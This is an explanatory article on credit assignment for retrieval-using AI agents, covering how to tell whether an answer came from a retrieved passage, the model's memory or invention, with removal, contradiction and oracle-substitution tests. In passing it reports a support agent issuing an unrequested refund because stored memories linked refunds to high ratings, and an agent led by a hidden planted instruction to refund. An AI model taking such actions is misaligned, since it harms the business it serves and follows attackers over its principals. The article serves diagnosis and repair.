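# Credit assignment in LLM harnesses: telling whether an agent used, ignored or hallucinated past what it retrieved

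## The possible sources of an agent's answer, and why they are hard to tell apart

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over several steps, looking things up and operating other software. Many agents answer questions from documents: the program searches a collection and gives the model what it finds, and the model writes a reply. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those inputs or steps produced the result. Anyone repairing an agent faces this problem, because replacing an outdated document can correct a wrong answer that came from it, but will change nothing if the model would have given the same answer with no document at all.

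A fact in a model's answer can come from its training or from its context. A model is trained on a very large body of text and can later reproduce much of what that text contained without having a document to consult. Researchers call this stored knowledge parametric memory because it resides in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The context is the text the model receives when it produces an output: instructions, the user's message, and any documents, tool results or notes from earlier sessions. Retrieval searches a collection for passages to add to the context.

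The harness is the software around the model. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it by four elements: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the context; and control mechanisms, such as limits and checks, that work regardless of whether the model follows instructions. The word has an older sense in "evaluation harness", a suite that runs a system on test tasks and grades the results afterwards, whereas an agent harness operates during the task. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, also describes the harness as the layer that provides tools and manages context. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds other functions, such as determining where to store state, when to validate a result and when to stop. A fault in an answer may therefore come from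 the model, a document or any part of the harness.

A trace is the recorded sequence of prompts, retrieved items, tool calls, tool results and outputs in one run. Anthropic, which also calls this a transcript or trajectory, distinguishes it from the outcome. For example, a booking agent can write at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A good trace shows what the model received and what it wrote, but not whether the first caused the second.

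### One answer and its possible histories

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks a support agent how long she has to return a pair of headphones. The agent searches the shop's documents and retrieves a passage from the returns policy saying that customers may return items for a refund within 30 days of delivery. The agent answers "30 days". The answer is correct, and nothing in the trace looks wrong.

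The model may have taken the figure from the passage and applied it correctly. It may also have misread the passage and still given the right number, for instance by taking it from a second sentence in which the shop promises to pay refunds within 30 days of receiving the goods. Or it may have ignored the passage. Evidence counts as ignored when it was relevant and in the context but had no effect on the output. Thirty days is a common refund window, so a model trained on many shop policies could produce the figure without any policy in its context. There is no sharp line between recall and invention here, because a model whose training text didn't include this shop's policy may still guess 30 based on what other shops usually offer.

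The cause may also lie in retrieval, which may have missed the policy altogether or found a version that the shop has since replaced. Even when the right evidence reaches the agent, the agent can misuse it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which deals with how agents reuse stored experience, lists overlooking a record, misinterpreting the scope within which it holds, and applying an old strategy where it no longer fits. It also counts rejecting a record as proper use when more reliable evidence contradicts it, so an answer that differs from a document doesn't prove that the agent ignored the document.

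In the table the true window is 30 days throughout.

| What happened | Window in the retrieved passage | Answer | Correct? | Agrees with the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage used correctly | 30 days | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Passage misread, right figure by luck | 30 days to return; 30 days for the shop to pay | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Passage ignored, memory right | 30 days | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
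| Passage ignored, lucky invention | 30 days | 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Passage misread | 30 days; 14 days for opened software | 14 days | No | No |
| Passage ignored, memory wrong | 30 days | 14 days | No | No |
| Passage ignored, figure invented | 30 days | 14 days | No | No |
| Outdated passage used | 60 days | 60 days | No | Yes |
| Outdated passage ignored, memory equally outdated | 60 days | 60 days | No | Yes |
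| Outdated passage ignored, memory right | 60 days | 30 days | Yes | No |
| Outdated passage misread | 60 days; 30 days for sale items | 30 days | Yes | No |
| Policy never retrieved, memory right | None | 30 days | Yes | Nothing to compare |
| Policy never retrieved, lucky invention | None | 30 days | Yes | Nothing to compare |

Every combination in the last two columns occurs with at least two different histories, so checking the answer against the facts and the document rules out some histories but never leaves only one.

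The term "hallucination" doesn't separate these sources either. A hallucination is output that neither the context nor the facts support. All three answers of "14 days" fit that definition, and in each case the agent hallucinated past the evidence, because the right figure was in the context. But the agent misread the context in one case, relied on memory in another and made up the figure in the third. Invented answers that happen to be right don't count as hallucinations, although the process that produced them was no sounder.

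### Why the trace does not settle the matter

The most obvious obstacle is that text doesn't show where it came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage containing that fact. The output is identical whether the model took "Berlin" from the passage or recalled it and then found a passage to match. There may also be nothing in the run that looks like an error. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that immediately issues a refund when a customer asks for news of a delayed shipment. The paper traces the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. The customer may well be pleased, so a search for failures would miss the run.

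Memory and documents also agree a great deal of the time. When two sources would each have produced the output alone, the output is overdetermined, and removing either source changes nothing. Write D = 1 if the policy is in the context, M = 1 if the model's memory supplies the figure, and Y = 1 if the agent answers "30 days". In the simplest overdetermined case

Y = 1 if D = 1 or M = 1.

When the policy and the memory are both present, removing only the policy leaves Y at 1. Removing only the memory would also leave Y at 1, if anyone could do it. Y falls to 0 only if both are removed. An investigator who tests one source at a time will therefore find that neither had any effect, even though together they fully explain the answer.

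*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a test of search agents on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions meant to require long web searches. With every tool switched off, one model got 44.5% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, and the average over six models was 26.1%. On new questions about obscure facts from the preceding 90 days, every model scored below 2%. A right answer without tools shows that memory could have been enough, but it does not prove that the same model relied on memory when it had tools.

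Documents also repeat one another. The shop's 30 days may appear in the policy, on a help page and in the order confirmation. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such repetition in long illustrated documents, where a chart and a paragraph often give the same number. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact appeared more than once. For 41 to 56% of these questions (the share varied by model), the model still answered correctly when they hid the location that the benchmark lists as the evidence, but not when they hid every copy they had found. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions for each of four models, but the gap is wide enough to stand out. Some answers stayed correct even with every known copy hidden, which the remaining text, the model's memory or a good guess could explain.

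When an answer depends on two sources together, testing them one at a time has the opposite problem and overstates the effect of each. To tell a customer that her return is still in time, the agent needs both the 30-day rule and the delivery date from her order. Removing either one makes the answer fail, so each appears fully responsible, and the two effects add up to twice the total. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) works through this double counting for failures that need two faulty steps at once.

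An agent's answer can also vary by chance between runs. A language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how widely it draws. Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, but Shah notes that models hosted on shared servers still vary, because rounding in the arithmetic depends on how the server groups requests. Suppose that, with the policy in its context, an agent answers "30 days" in nine runs out of ten and "14 days" in the other. Someone then removes the policy, runs the agent once and gets "14 days". That single result is weak evidence that the policy mattered, because the agent would give the same answer one time in ten with the policy in place.

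In a run of many steps, early material often affects the answer indirectly, by changing what the agent retrieves later. Suppose the agent first looks up the order and finds that an outside seller supplied the headphones, then searches for the returns policy that covers outside sellers. The order record contains no refund window, but without it the agent would have fetched a different policy. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a similar case, in which an agent had to name the political party of the 6th governor of Hawaii. The first useful passage gave only the governor's name, Linda Lingle, so a reader could not have answered from it alone. The agent put the name into its next query, and the results gave her party.

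For 1,000 questions, the same researchers deleted each document their agent had read, one at a time, and re-ran the rest of the search. They classed 35.7% of the documents as bridges, meaning that deleting the document made the run worse even though it did not help a separate reader who saw only that document and the question. That share is probably too high, because it comes from one small model and counts any net harm above zero, some of which may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, it is hard to doubt that a document can affect an answer by steering later searches, and memory can do the same. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of the agents' search queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning. For example, an agent can recall "30 days", search for "30-day refund policy" and retrieve a passage that agrees with what it recalled.

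Delayed effects also make it easy to blame the wrong step. Shah imagines a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The money leaves at the tool call, but the agent had already committed to the refund one step earlier.

A model's account of where it got the refund window can be wrong, just as the refund window itself can be, because both are outputs of the same model. This applies whether someone asks the model for its source or the model volunteers one with a phrase such as "according to our returns policy". Wallat and colleagues treat citations that a model writes along with its answer as a kind of self-explanation, and find that some do not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

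### Supporting an answer and causing it

Much of the confusion comes from the word "attribution", which two fields use to mean different things. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives each meaning its own name. Corroborative attribution identifies the inputs that support an output, whether or not they caused it, while contributive attribution identifies the inputs that caused it.

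Corroboration depends only on whether the answer follows from the source text. The policy would corroborate the answer "30 days" equally well if a different model, or a human clerk, had given it. Contribution depends on the particular model and on what it would have answered without the source. Worledge and colleagues defined contribution for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source, and *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to passages in the context.

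The comparison also needs a rule for what counts as a different output. Worledge and colleagues propose comparing meaning. In their example, a model with the source gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If it answers "3,475,000 meters" without the source, the source did not contribute, but if it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did. By the same rule, "30 days" and "thirty days" count as the same output, while "a few weeks" counts as a different one.

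In the refund case, either kind of attribution can hold without the other. If the agent answers from memory while the policy is in its context, the policy corroborates the answer but does not contribute to it. A help page that also gives 30 days but never reached the model corroborates a 30-day answer but cannot have contributed to it. If the agent misreads the exception for opened software and answers "14 days", the passage contributes to an answer it does not support. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal influence on it.

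A customer who wants to know whether the answer is right usually needs only corroboration. The person who maintains the agent needs to know whether a passage contributed to the answer, because changing the passage can change the answer only if the passage influences it.

### Why a causal claim needs a changed run

The claim that the policy caused the answer is about what would have happened if the policy had been missing or different, but a trace records only the run that took place. A common practice is to have a person or a judge (a language model that reads an output or a trace and assigns a label) name the cause of a failure from the finished transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that this method cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it.

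Collecting more traces does not solve this problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 24,000 recorded runs from a safety test in which attackers plant harmful instructions where an agent will read them. Responses from online services had carried the instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks that they analysed, but the test's designers had put the instructions there in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the first figure alone does not show that agents are more vulnerable to service responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference. A shop that finds its help page in the context of most wrong refund answers should likewise check how often the page is in the context of right ones.

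The remedy is to run the agent again with one thing altered. The simplest alteration is an ablation, which removes a single input or component. Where the point of interest lies in the middle of a run, replay restores the run to an earlier step and lets the agent continue from there, with or without a change. Because outputs vary, the quantity to estimate is a difference between probabilities:

effect = P("30 days" with the policy) − P("30 days" without the policy).

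If repeated runs give the right answer at a rate of 0.90 with the policy and 0.60 without it, the policy's average effect is 0.30. We can't tell from this average whether this customer's answer depended on the policy. If the policy never turns a right answer into a wrong one, then 60 of every 90 right answers would have been right without it, and the chance that this customer's right answer depended on it is one in three.

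An agent may often take the same action without the evidence it retrieved. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports an experiment on 43 cases in which an agent should consult certain records before acting. Withholding one decisive record made the three agents act less often, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of the runs without it. A reader of the original traces would have seen the record before the action, but could not have told which actions depended on it.

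The two runs must differ in nothing else. *MemoReason* (2026), which compares how models reason over factual and fictitious documents, builds both from the same templates for this reason. If the fictitious version also had different sentences and questions, a lower score might reflect a harder task and have nothing to do with memory. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that interventional tests like this remain uncommon, and lists irreversible actions, dependence on outside systems and cost as likely obstacles. For example, rerunning an agent to learn why it issued a refund could issue another real refund each time.

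### What "used" can mean

"The agent used the policy" can mean at least four different things. The weakest is that the policy was present, meaning it was in the context when the model wrote its answer. Presence makes use possible but doesn't show that the model used the policy.

The policy was necessary if the answer would have been less likely without it, and sufficient if it would have produced the answer without the rest of the context. Qian and colleagues turn both ideas into scores for a single sentence s, given an action a and the full context C:

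drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | C).

A large drop indicates that s is necessary. A hold near zero or above indicates that s is sufficient, since the sentence alone keeps the action about as likely as the full context does. With the earlier probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60, the drop for the policy is log(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41 in natural logarithms. If memory would nearly always supply the figure, so that the probability without the policy is 0.89, the drop shrinks to 0.01 while the hold stays close to zero. The policy is then sufficient but unnecessary, as expected when the answer is overdetermined. In this situation, the hold score can also make an irrelevant sentence look sufficient. A sentence about the shop's opening hours, left alone with the customer's question, might also leave "30 days" at 0.89, because memory supplies the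 figure. Establishing sufficiency therefore requires a further comparison with no evidence at all.

The remaining sense is that the model's internal computation drew the figure from the policy's words. Running the model with altered inputs cannot show whether this happened. Yuan and colleagues note that, in their own masking experiments, if two regions of a document state the same fact, hiding either or both cannot reveal which one the model read.

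Some published measures of use match none of the four. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that agents used less than a third of the supporting evidence they retrieved, counting evidence as used if it appears in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. Evidence would therefore count as used even if the model had recalled the same fact from memory, and might not count if it influenced the next search without being mentioned. In the refund case, if a model copies "30 days" from the policy but would have recalled the same figure without it, the model has used the policy in every sense except the one that a removal test measures.

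## Recording the run and finding whether the information reached the model

Some wrong answers occur because the right information never reached the model. An investigation should check for this first, because it requires no new experiment if the harness kept records of the run.

### What to record

The most valuable record is the final prompt, the exact text that the harness sent to the model after cutting, summarising and arranging its parts. Logging the parts separately isn't enough, because the harness may shorten them before sending them. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) gave a small model transcripts of customer-service conversations. The transcripts averaged about 2,118 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but the setup truncated inputs at 2,048. A log of the full transcripts would include text that the model never received.

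Each missing record leaves a different question open.

| Record | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|
| Final prompt, exactly as sent | Did the model receive the fact at all? |
| Every search query, with the items returned and their ranks | Did the search miss the passage, or did the harness drop it later? |
| Version of each document at the time of the run | Was the passage current, or had the shop already replaced it? |
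| Tool calls and their full results | Did a wrong figure come from the tool or from the model? |
| Model name and version, as the provider returned it | Did the model change between the failure and the re-run? |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and random seed | Does a new answer reflect the change someone made, or only chance? |

Recording the model's name may not be enough to identify the version that ran, because providers update models behind a fixed name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of coding models, lists the names that four providers returned for five models during its test. Some carry a date, such as gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17, but one, deepseek-chat, is only an alias that does not identify a version.

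Reusing a seed, the number that starts a random generator, repeats the same random draws if the service supports this, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer. In *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Du (2026) regenerated 1,200 wrong answers with random sampling switched off, and ten of the failures did not recur. Anyone who had edited the evidence in one of those ten cases would have wrongly credited the edit with fixing the answer.

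### Five checks in order

With these records, an investigator can work through five questions and stop at the first "no".

1. Did the store contain the fact? This means searching the documents as they stood on the day, and doing so directly, since the agent's own search tool may be the faulty part. With stored memories the fault may lie further back, in how the agent wrote the note.
2. Did the search return it? The answer is in the results of every query the agent made. A passage at rank 40 is a different problem from a passage that never appeared.
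3. Did it survive into the final prompt? A long document may have lost its end, or a summary may have kept "customers can return items" and lost "30 days".
4. Was the context sufficient to answer the question? The returns policy alone can't tell a customer whether her own return is still in time.
5. Did the model use it? A "no" to any earlier question makes this one pointless for the missing fact.

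Many agents see a list of search results and then choose which pages to open, so evidence can also get lost between the second and third checks. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces five wrong answers by hand. In three of them, no search returned a page with the answer. In the fourth, the results included three of the four right pages, but the agent opened sections of a different page, a list of the largest mosques, and answered "Faisal Mosque" instead of "Taj-ul-Masajid". Only the last run failed at the fifth check, because the agent opened a section containing the answer, "Red", but answered "white".

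Correct runs deserve the same checks. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) examined whether airline-service agents had gathered enough information before taking actions that changed a record. It found hidden failures to do so in 8 to 17% of the runs with such actions, even when the final outcome was the expected one.

### When the search returns a different passage

The second check looks easy to automate by marking the right passage in advance and measuring recall, the share of searches that return it. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein tested whether recall predicts how useful the retrieved text is, using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's rules.

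They took airline conversations at the point where the agent was about to act, and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decide whether the action should go ahead, be checked further or be refused. The model's input was a short summary of the request, the evidence so far, the applicable rule and the type of action. In 85 test cases from 15 tasks, they changed only the line with the rule. The score below, macro-F1, averages accuracy-like scores for the three decisions (maximum 1). The last column shows results for a larger model on the same test.

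| Rule line in the input | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | 0.604 | 0.467 |
| Top search result | 0.580 | 0.450 |
| Random other statement | 0.315 | 0.334 |
| No rule line | 0.206 | 0.285 |

The top search result was the correct rule in only 7% of cases, so the search nearly always failed when judged by recall. The 3B model was still almost as accurate with the search results as with the correct rule.

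Recall was misleading because it credits only the marked passage. Of the 79 results that did not match, one annotator judged 10 sufficient for the decision and 10 more partly relevant. The remaining 59 did not apply as rules, and many were facts about bookings. They were still much closer than random statements to the customer's situation in wording and topic, which may be why they helped. Length may also have contributed, because the retrieved statements averaged 21 tokens and the random ones 10.

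The wrong rule could still be much worse than the correct one, since the 95% interval for the difference between the first two rows at 3B runs from −0.23 to +0.21. With some other training settings, the correct rule did clearly better. The search also covered only 122 short statements written for the benchmark. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to large collections of ordinary documents and would be a more realistic place to repeat the test.

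Retrieval scores can also improve while the model's answers get worse. *The 99% Success Paradox* describes a task in which each query had more than 500 relevant items. Returning 100 items instead of 10 raised the share of queries with at least one relevant result to 100%, but the model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16%. The answer depends on the whole text that the model received, which is the subject of the fourth check.

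### Whether the context was sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this check. A question Q and a context C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ to Q is plausible given the information in C. Applying the test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so it works on live questions as well as benchmarks.

Sufficiency here depends only on the text, so a context can be sufficient even if no model uses it. The previous section instead called a passage sufficient if it would have caused the model to give its answer.

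Under this definition, the shop's outdated policy, with its 60-day window, is sufficient context because it supports a plausible answer, even though that answer is wrong. Finding that error requires a separate check of document versions. If the context contains both the old and the new policy and nothing shows which one applies, it is insufficient because the two policies contradict each other. For a question that needs several facts, sufficient context must contain all of them and the connections between them.

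Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge to apply the definition. Given one worked example, it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking only whether the context contained the known answer matched the labels in 81% of cases. That check fails when the answer string appears for an unrelated reason, like the second "30 days" in the shop's policy. A version of the judge that needed less compute read the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens and called the whole context sufficient if any one piece was. It could miss a case where the return window is in one piece and the delivery date in another.

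The model scores are now out of date, but the pattern is still useful. On questions that people had labelled as having sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly 14.3% of the time and GPT-4o 12.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong only 3.2% of the time, partly because it declined to answer 11.1% of the questions. On standard benchmarks, leading models also answered correctly in 35 to 62% of cases where the judge found the context insufficient. Some of those questions were yes-or-no, so a guess had an even chance of being right. In others, the context supplied one missing step and the model remembered the rest, or the judge had made a mistake. Whether an answer is right therefore doesn't prove whether the context was sufficient.

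### Comparing the answer with the retrieved text

For the fifth check, a common first step is to compare the answer with the passages claim by claim. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, use one language model to split the answer and a reference answer into separate claims, and then to check which texts support each claim. Their main measures of the model's behaviour are ratios of counts:

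context utilisation = reference claims found in both the passages and the answer ÷ reference claims found in the passages

noise sensitivity = wrong answer claims found in the passages ÷ all answer claims

hallucination = wrong answer claims found in no passage ÷ all answer claims

self-knowledge = correct answer claims found in no passage ÷ all answer claims

A claim is wrong here if the reference answer does not support it. Ru and colleagues also divide noise sensitivity into two types, according to whether the passage that came with the wrong claim contains any correct claims.

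Suppose the reference answer about the headphones has four claims: the window is 30 days, it starts at delivery, the shop pays the postage, and the refund goes to the original card. The passages contain the first three. The agent's answer makes five claims, of which the window, the starting point and the card are correct. It wrongly adds that exchanges are possible for 60 days, which it could have read on an old page, and that the customer must phone first, which appears nowhere. Context utilisation is 2/3, because the answer left out the postage. Noise sensitivity, hallucination and self-knowledge are each 1/5.

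In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 with the better of two search methods had a context utilisation of 60.4%, hallucination of 5.7% and self-knowledge of 1.4%. With the weaker search, hallucination was higher, at 8.7%, but noise from useful passages was lower, at 26.2% compared with 28.9%. Better retrieval had reduced hallucination but also brought in more text to misread. Ru and colleagues checked their overall scores against people's preferences between answers and found a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two people. This supports the method as a measure of answer quality, but it is much weaker evidence that the other ratios locate faults correctly.

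These ratios measure corroborative attribution, so none of them establishes a cause. Context utilisation counts the policy as used even if the model would have answered "30 days" without it. Self-knowledge can be too low, because it leaves out anything the model remembered that also appears in a passage. It can also be too high, because a claim found in no retrieved passage may have come from the customer's message. A wrong "60 days" counts as noise from an outdated page even if the model had memorised the same outdated figure. The sufficient-context test provides even less evidence about cause, because it doesn't use the answer.

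### Oracle substitution

In oracle substitution, the investigator finds the right passages by hand, puts them into the context in place of what the agent retrieved, and runs the model again. "Oracle" here means a source of evidence that is always right. If the answer becomes correct, better evidence can repair the failure. If it stays wrong, something after retrieval is also at fault.

Suppose the shop collects 100 wrong answers for which its staff know the correct answer and the passages that support it. They run the first four checks and assign each wrong answer to the first check it fails. Then they re-run every case twice, once unchanged and once with only the supporting passages. The numbers are invented.

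| First fault found | Failures | Right when re-run unchanged | Right with the correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact not in the store | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Search did not return it | 34 | 3 | 26 |
| Harness dropped it before the final prompt | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Context insufficient for another reason | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Context sufficient, answer still wrong | 34 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 56 |

According to the records, the needed information never reached the model in 66 failures and did reach it in 34. Supplying the correct passages fixed 48 of the 66, but 6 of the 66 came right when rerun with no change, so the passages account for about 42 repairs. The other 18 had a second fault, which the shop would otherwise have found only after paying for a better search engine. Among the 34, supplying only the correct passages worked slightly better than rerunning with the original context, which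 suggests that surrounding text distracted the model in a few cases. In the remaining 26, the model failed to read, apply or trust the right passage even when given no other passages. A real investigation would repeat each run several times before relying on differences this small.

The substitution can also be narrower. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) first restricts the search to the right company filing, then to the right pages within it. If accuracy jumps at the first restriction, the search was choosing the wrong filing, and if it jumps only at the second, the search was finding the right filing but missing the right pages.

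To judge a whole system, Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares four conditions: no evidence, the full context, the retrieved evidence and the oracle evidence. The idea is to see how much of the oracle's advantage the system recovers, which in its simplest form is

share recovered = (accuracy with retrieved evidence − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with oracle evidence − accuracy with none).

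If accuracy is 40% with no evidence, 70% with retrieved evidence and 90% with oracle evidence, the system recovers 60% of the oracle's advantage over no evidence. If the model already gets 88% with no evidence, that advantage is only two points and the ratio means very little. Questions that the model can answer from memory therefore suit this test poorly.

Testing with only oracle evidence also overestimates how well the model will do after a real search, which returns other text too. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026) placed the right evidence among growing amounts of irrelevant material and found that accuracy fell, although the evidence was always present. In its formula, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of retrieving the evidence times the chance of using it once retrieved. This omits answers that are right without the evidence, which Joren and colleagues found to be common. With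 an agent, the tester must also choose where to insert the passage. Adding it just before the final answer leaves the earlier searches unchanged, while adding it sooner changes what the agent does next and requires a faithful replay of the run.

### Where recent systems fail

The main cause of failure differed between systems in two 2026 studies. In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026), a retail system answered 97 to 99% of questions correctly when given oracle evidence, so nearly all its failures came from not finding the evidence. In *Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026), two agents that operate business software completed only 25.6% and 35.9% of their runs even when given the correct specification, mainly because they failed to use the tools or sent incomplete data. Much of this difference is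 probably because the retail system had to state an answer, while the business agents had to carry out an operation.

A model can have a fact in its context and still fail to use it. In *RECON* (2026), a test of agent memory, models that received every stored entry scored 14.8%, compared with 54.2% with an oracle context. Even with the oracle context, they scored only 41.2% on questions about hypothetical changes and 33.3% on questions about time constraints.

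Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, classified the errors of six search agents on 830 hard questions. For five of the agents, 51.6 to 64.1% of errors were runs that never found a document marked as containing the answer. The sixth agent, Kimi K2.6, had found such a document in 52.0% of its failures. Deepseek V4 Pro was almost as accurate as Kimi K2.6 (68.6% against 69.2%) but failed more often at retrieval, so the two need different fixes.

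These shares depend on how the researchers count. Liu and colleagues treat a run as having found the evidence once one marked document appears in its results, but their search tool shows only the first part of a long document, so some of the failures they place after retrieval may belong to the third or fourth check. Leaving out unfinished runs lowers Kimi's share of retrieval failures from 48.0% to 24.4%.

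For agents with stored memories, *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) attributes errors on 11 to 46% of all questions to retrieval, depending on the setup, and errors on only 4 to 8% to failure to use what was retrieved. Very small models showed a different pattern in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), which examined 2,588 wrong answers that four of them gave despite having the right passage. In most cases, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

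Newer work also confirms that finding facts in a text and avoiding fabrication are separate abilities. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on finding facts in long documents but had a fabrication rate of 30.4% when asked about things that did not exist. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 open-weight models and found fabrication rates from 1.19% to over 25%, rising steeply with the length of the context. Models can also make mistakes by following the context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave six recent models deliberately misleading context. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted best but still followed it in 40.4% of cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash followed it in 81.9%. This test is harsher than an ordinary outdated page, so these rates don't predict how often a shop's model would be misled.

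Du's experiment is the closest to the shop's exercise. In 600 of the recurring failures, the context lacked at least one passage that the question needed. Adding the missing passages repaired 197 of these failures (32.8%). To control for length, Du compared real passages with irrelevant text of equal length in a separate sample, and the real ones repaired 22 percentage points more. But across all 1,190 recurring failures, 64.6% stayed wrong after every edit, including adding missing passages, removing unhelpful ones and doing both. The model had only about 4 billion parameters, so a larger one would probably benefit more.

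Du also trained a program to predict, from the complete failed run, which of these edits would work. It got the full pattern right for 63.7% of failures, slightly less than the 64.6% for always guessing that none would work. Three other small models, tested on a shared set of questions, often responded differently to the same edits.

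## Removing or changing the evidence to see whether the answer moves

The records can show that the right passage reached the model, but not that it influenced the answer. Testing for influence requires running the query again with the passage removed or altered. Oracle substitution improves the evidence to see whether a wrong answer becomes right. Withholding or contradicting the evidence also works on right answers, because the test is only whether the answer changes.

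### Four versions of the same query

The tester runs one query under four conditions.

1. Intact: the model receives the final prompt exactly as the harness sent it.
2. Withheld: the tester takes out the passage and every other copy of the fact, and leaves the rest of the prompt alone.
3. Contradicted: the passage stays, but the tester changes the one fact that matters, for example from 30 days to 14.
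4. Closed-book: the model receives only the question, with no documents and no tools.

The withheld and closed-book conditions can give different results. When only the passage is withheld, the prompt still contains other documents, which may hold clues, and the harness's instructions, which may forbid answers that no document supports. A closed-book run comes closer to measuring what the model can answer from memory alone. Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, so replacing it with an unrelated passage of similar length is safer.

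The edit should change as little as possible. *MemoReason* notes that some earlier tests rewrote whole passages, which can also change where the evidence appears. The new value should appear nowhere else in the prompt. If the shop's policy already gave 14 days for opened software, a reply of "14 days" could come from either the edit or the software rule, so 21 would be a better choice.

A stricter version uses two edits. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a paper on storing documents in small additions to a model's weights, makes two copies of a passage that differ only in one fact, gives that fact a different invented value in each, and asks the same question about both. If the answer switches from one invented value to the other, the model can't be recalling it from training, because neither value appeared there.

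Each answer then goes into one of three groups: it matches the edited value, it matches the original value, or it matches neither. The last group includes refusals and answers that mention both figures. The tester repeats every condition with the same settings and computes two differences:

removal effect = P("30 days", intact) − P("30 days", withheld)

contradiction effect = P("14 days", contradicted) − P("14 days", intact).

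The contradiction effect subtracts the intact rate because the model may occasionally answer "14 days" anyway. With n runs per condition and observed rates p₁ and p₂, an approximate 95% interval for either difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n].

This formula is unreliable for small n or for rates very close to 0 or 1. It also covers only chance variation between runs of this one query. A claim about the agent in general requires many different queries, with the interval calculated across them.

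### The refund case in numbers

Suppose the shop runs the headphones query 100 times under each condition. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | "30 days" | "14 days" | Other answer or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95 | 1 | 4 |
| Withheld | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Contradicted (the policy gives 14 days) | 11 | 85 | 4 |
| Closed-book | 88 | 3 | 9 |

The removal effect is 5 percentage points, with an interval from about −2 to +12. From this result alone, someone would probably conclude that the model had ignored the policy. If the two rates stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero with about 212 or more runs per condition, but the effect would still be only 5 points.

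The contradiction effect is 84 points, with an interval from about 77 to 91, so the model reads the policy and usually follows it over its memory. Removing the policy changed little because the policy and the model's memory support the same answer. Only the contradicted runs show the policy's influence.

The four conditions don't show where the "30 days" in the original run came from. The model might copy the figure from the policy and fall back on memory only when there is no policy. Or it might recall the figure, check it against the policy, and change it only if the two disagree. Both procedures produce "30 days" in the intact, withheld and closed-book runs and "14 days" in the contradicted runs. But in the original run, the figure would come from the policy under the first procedure and from memory under the second. The conditions can't separate the procedures because policy and memory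 agree in the original run, and each alteration either removes one of them or makes them disagree. A surprising figure may also attract more of the model's attention than an expected one.

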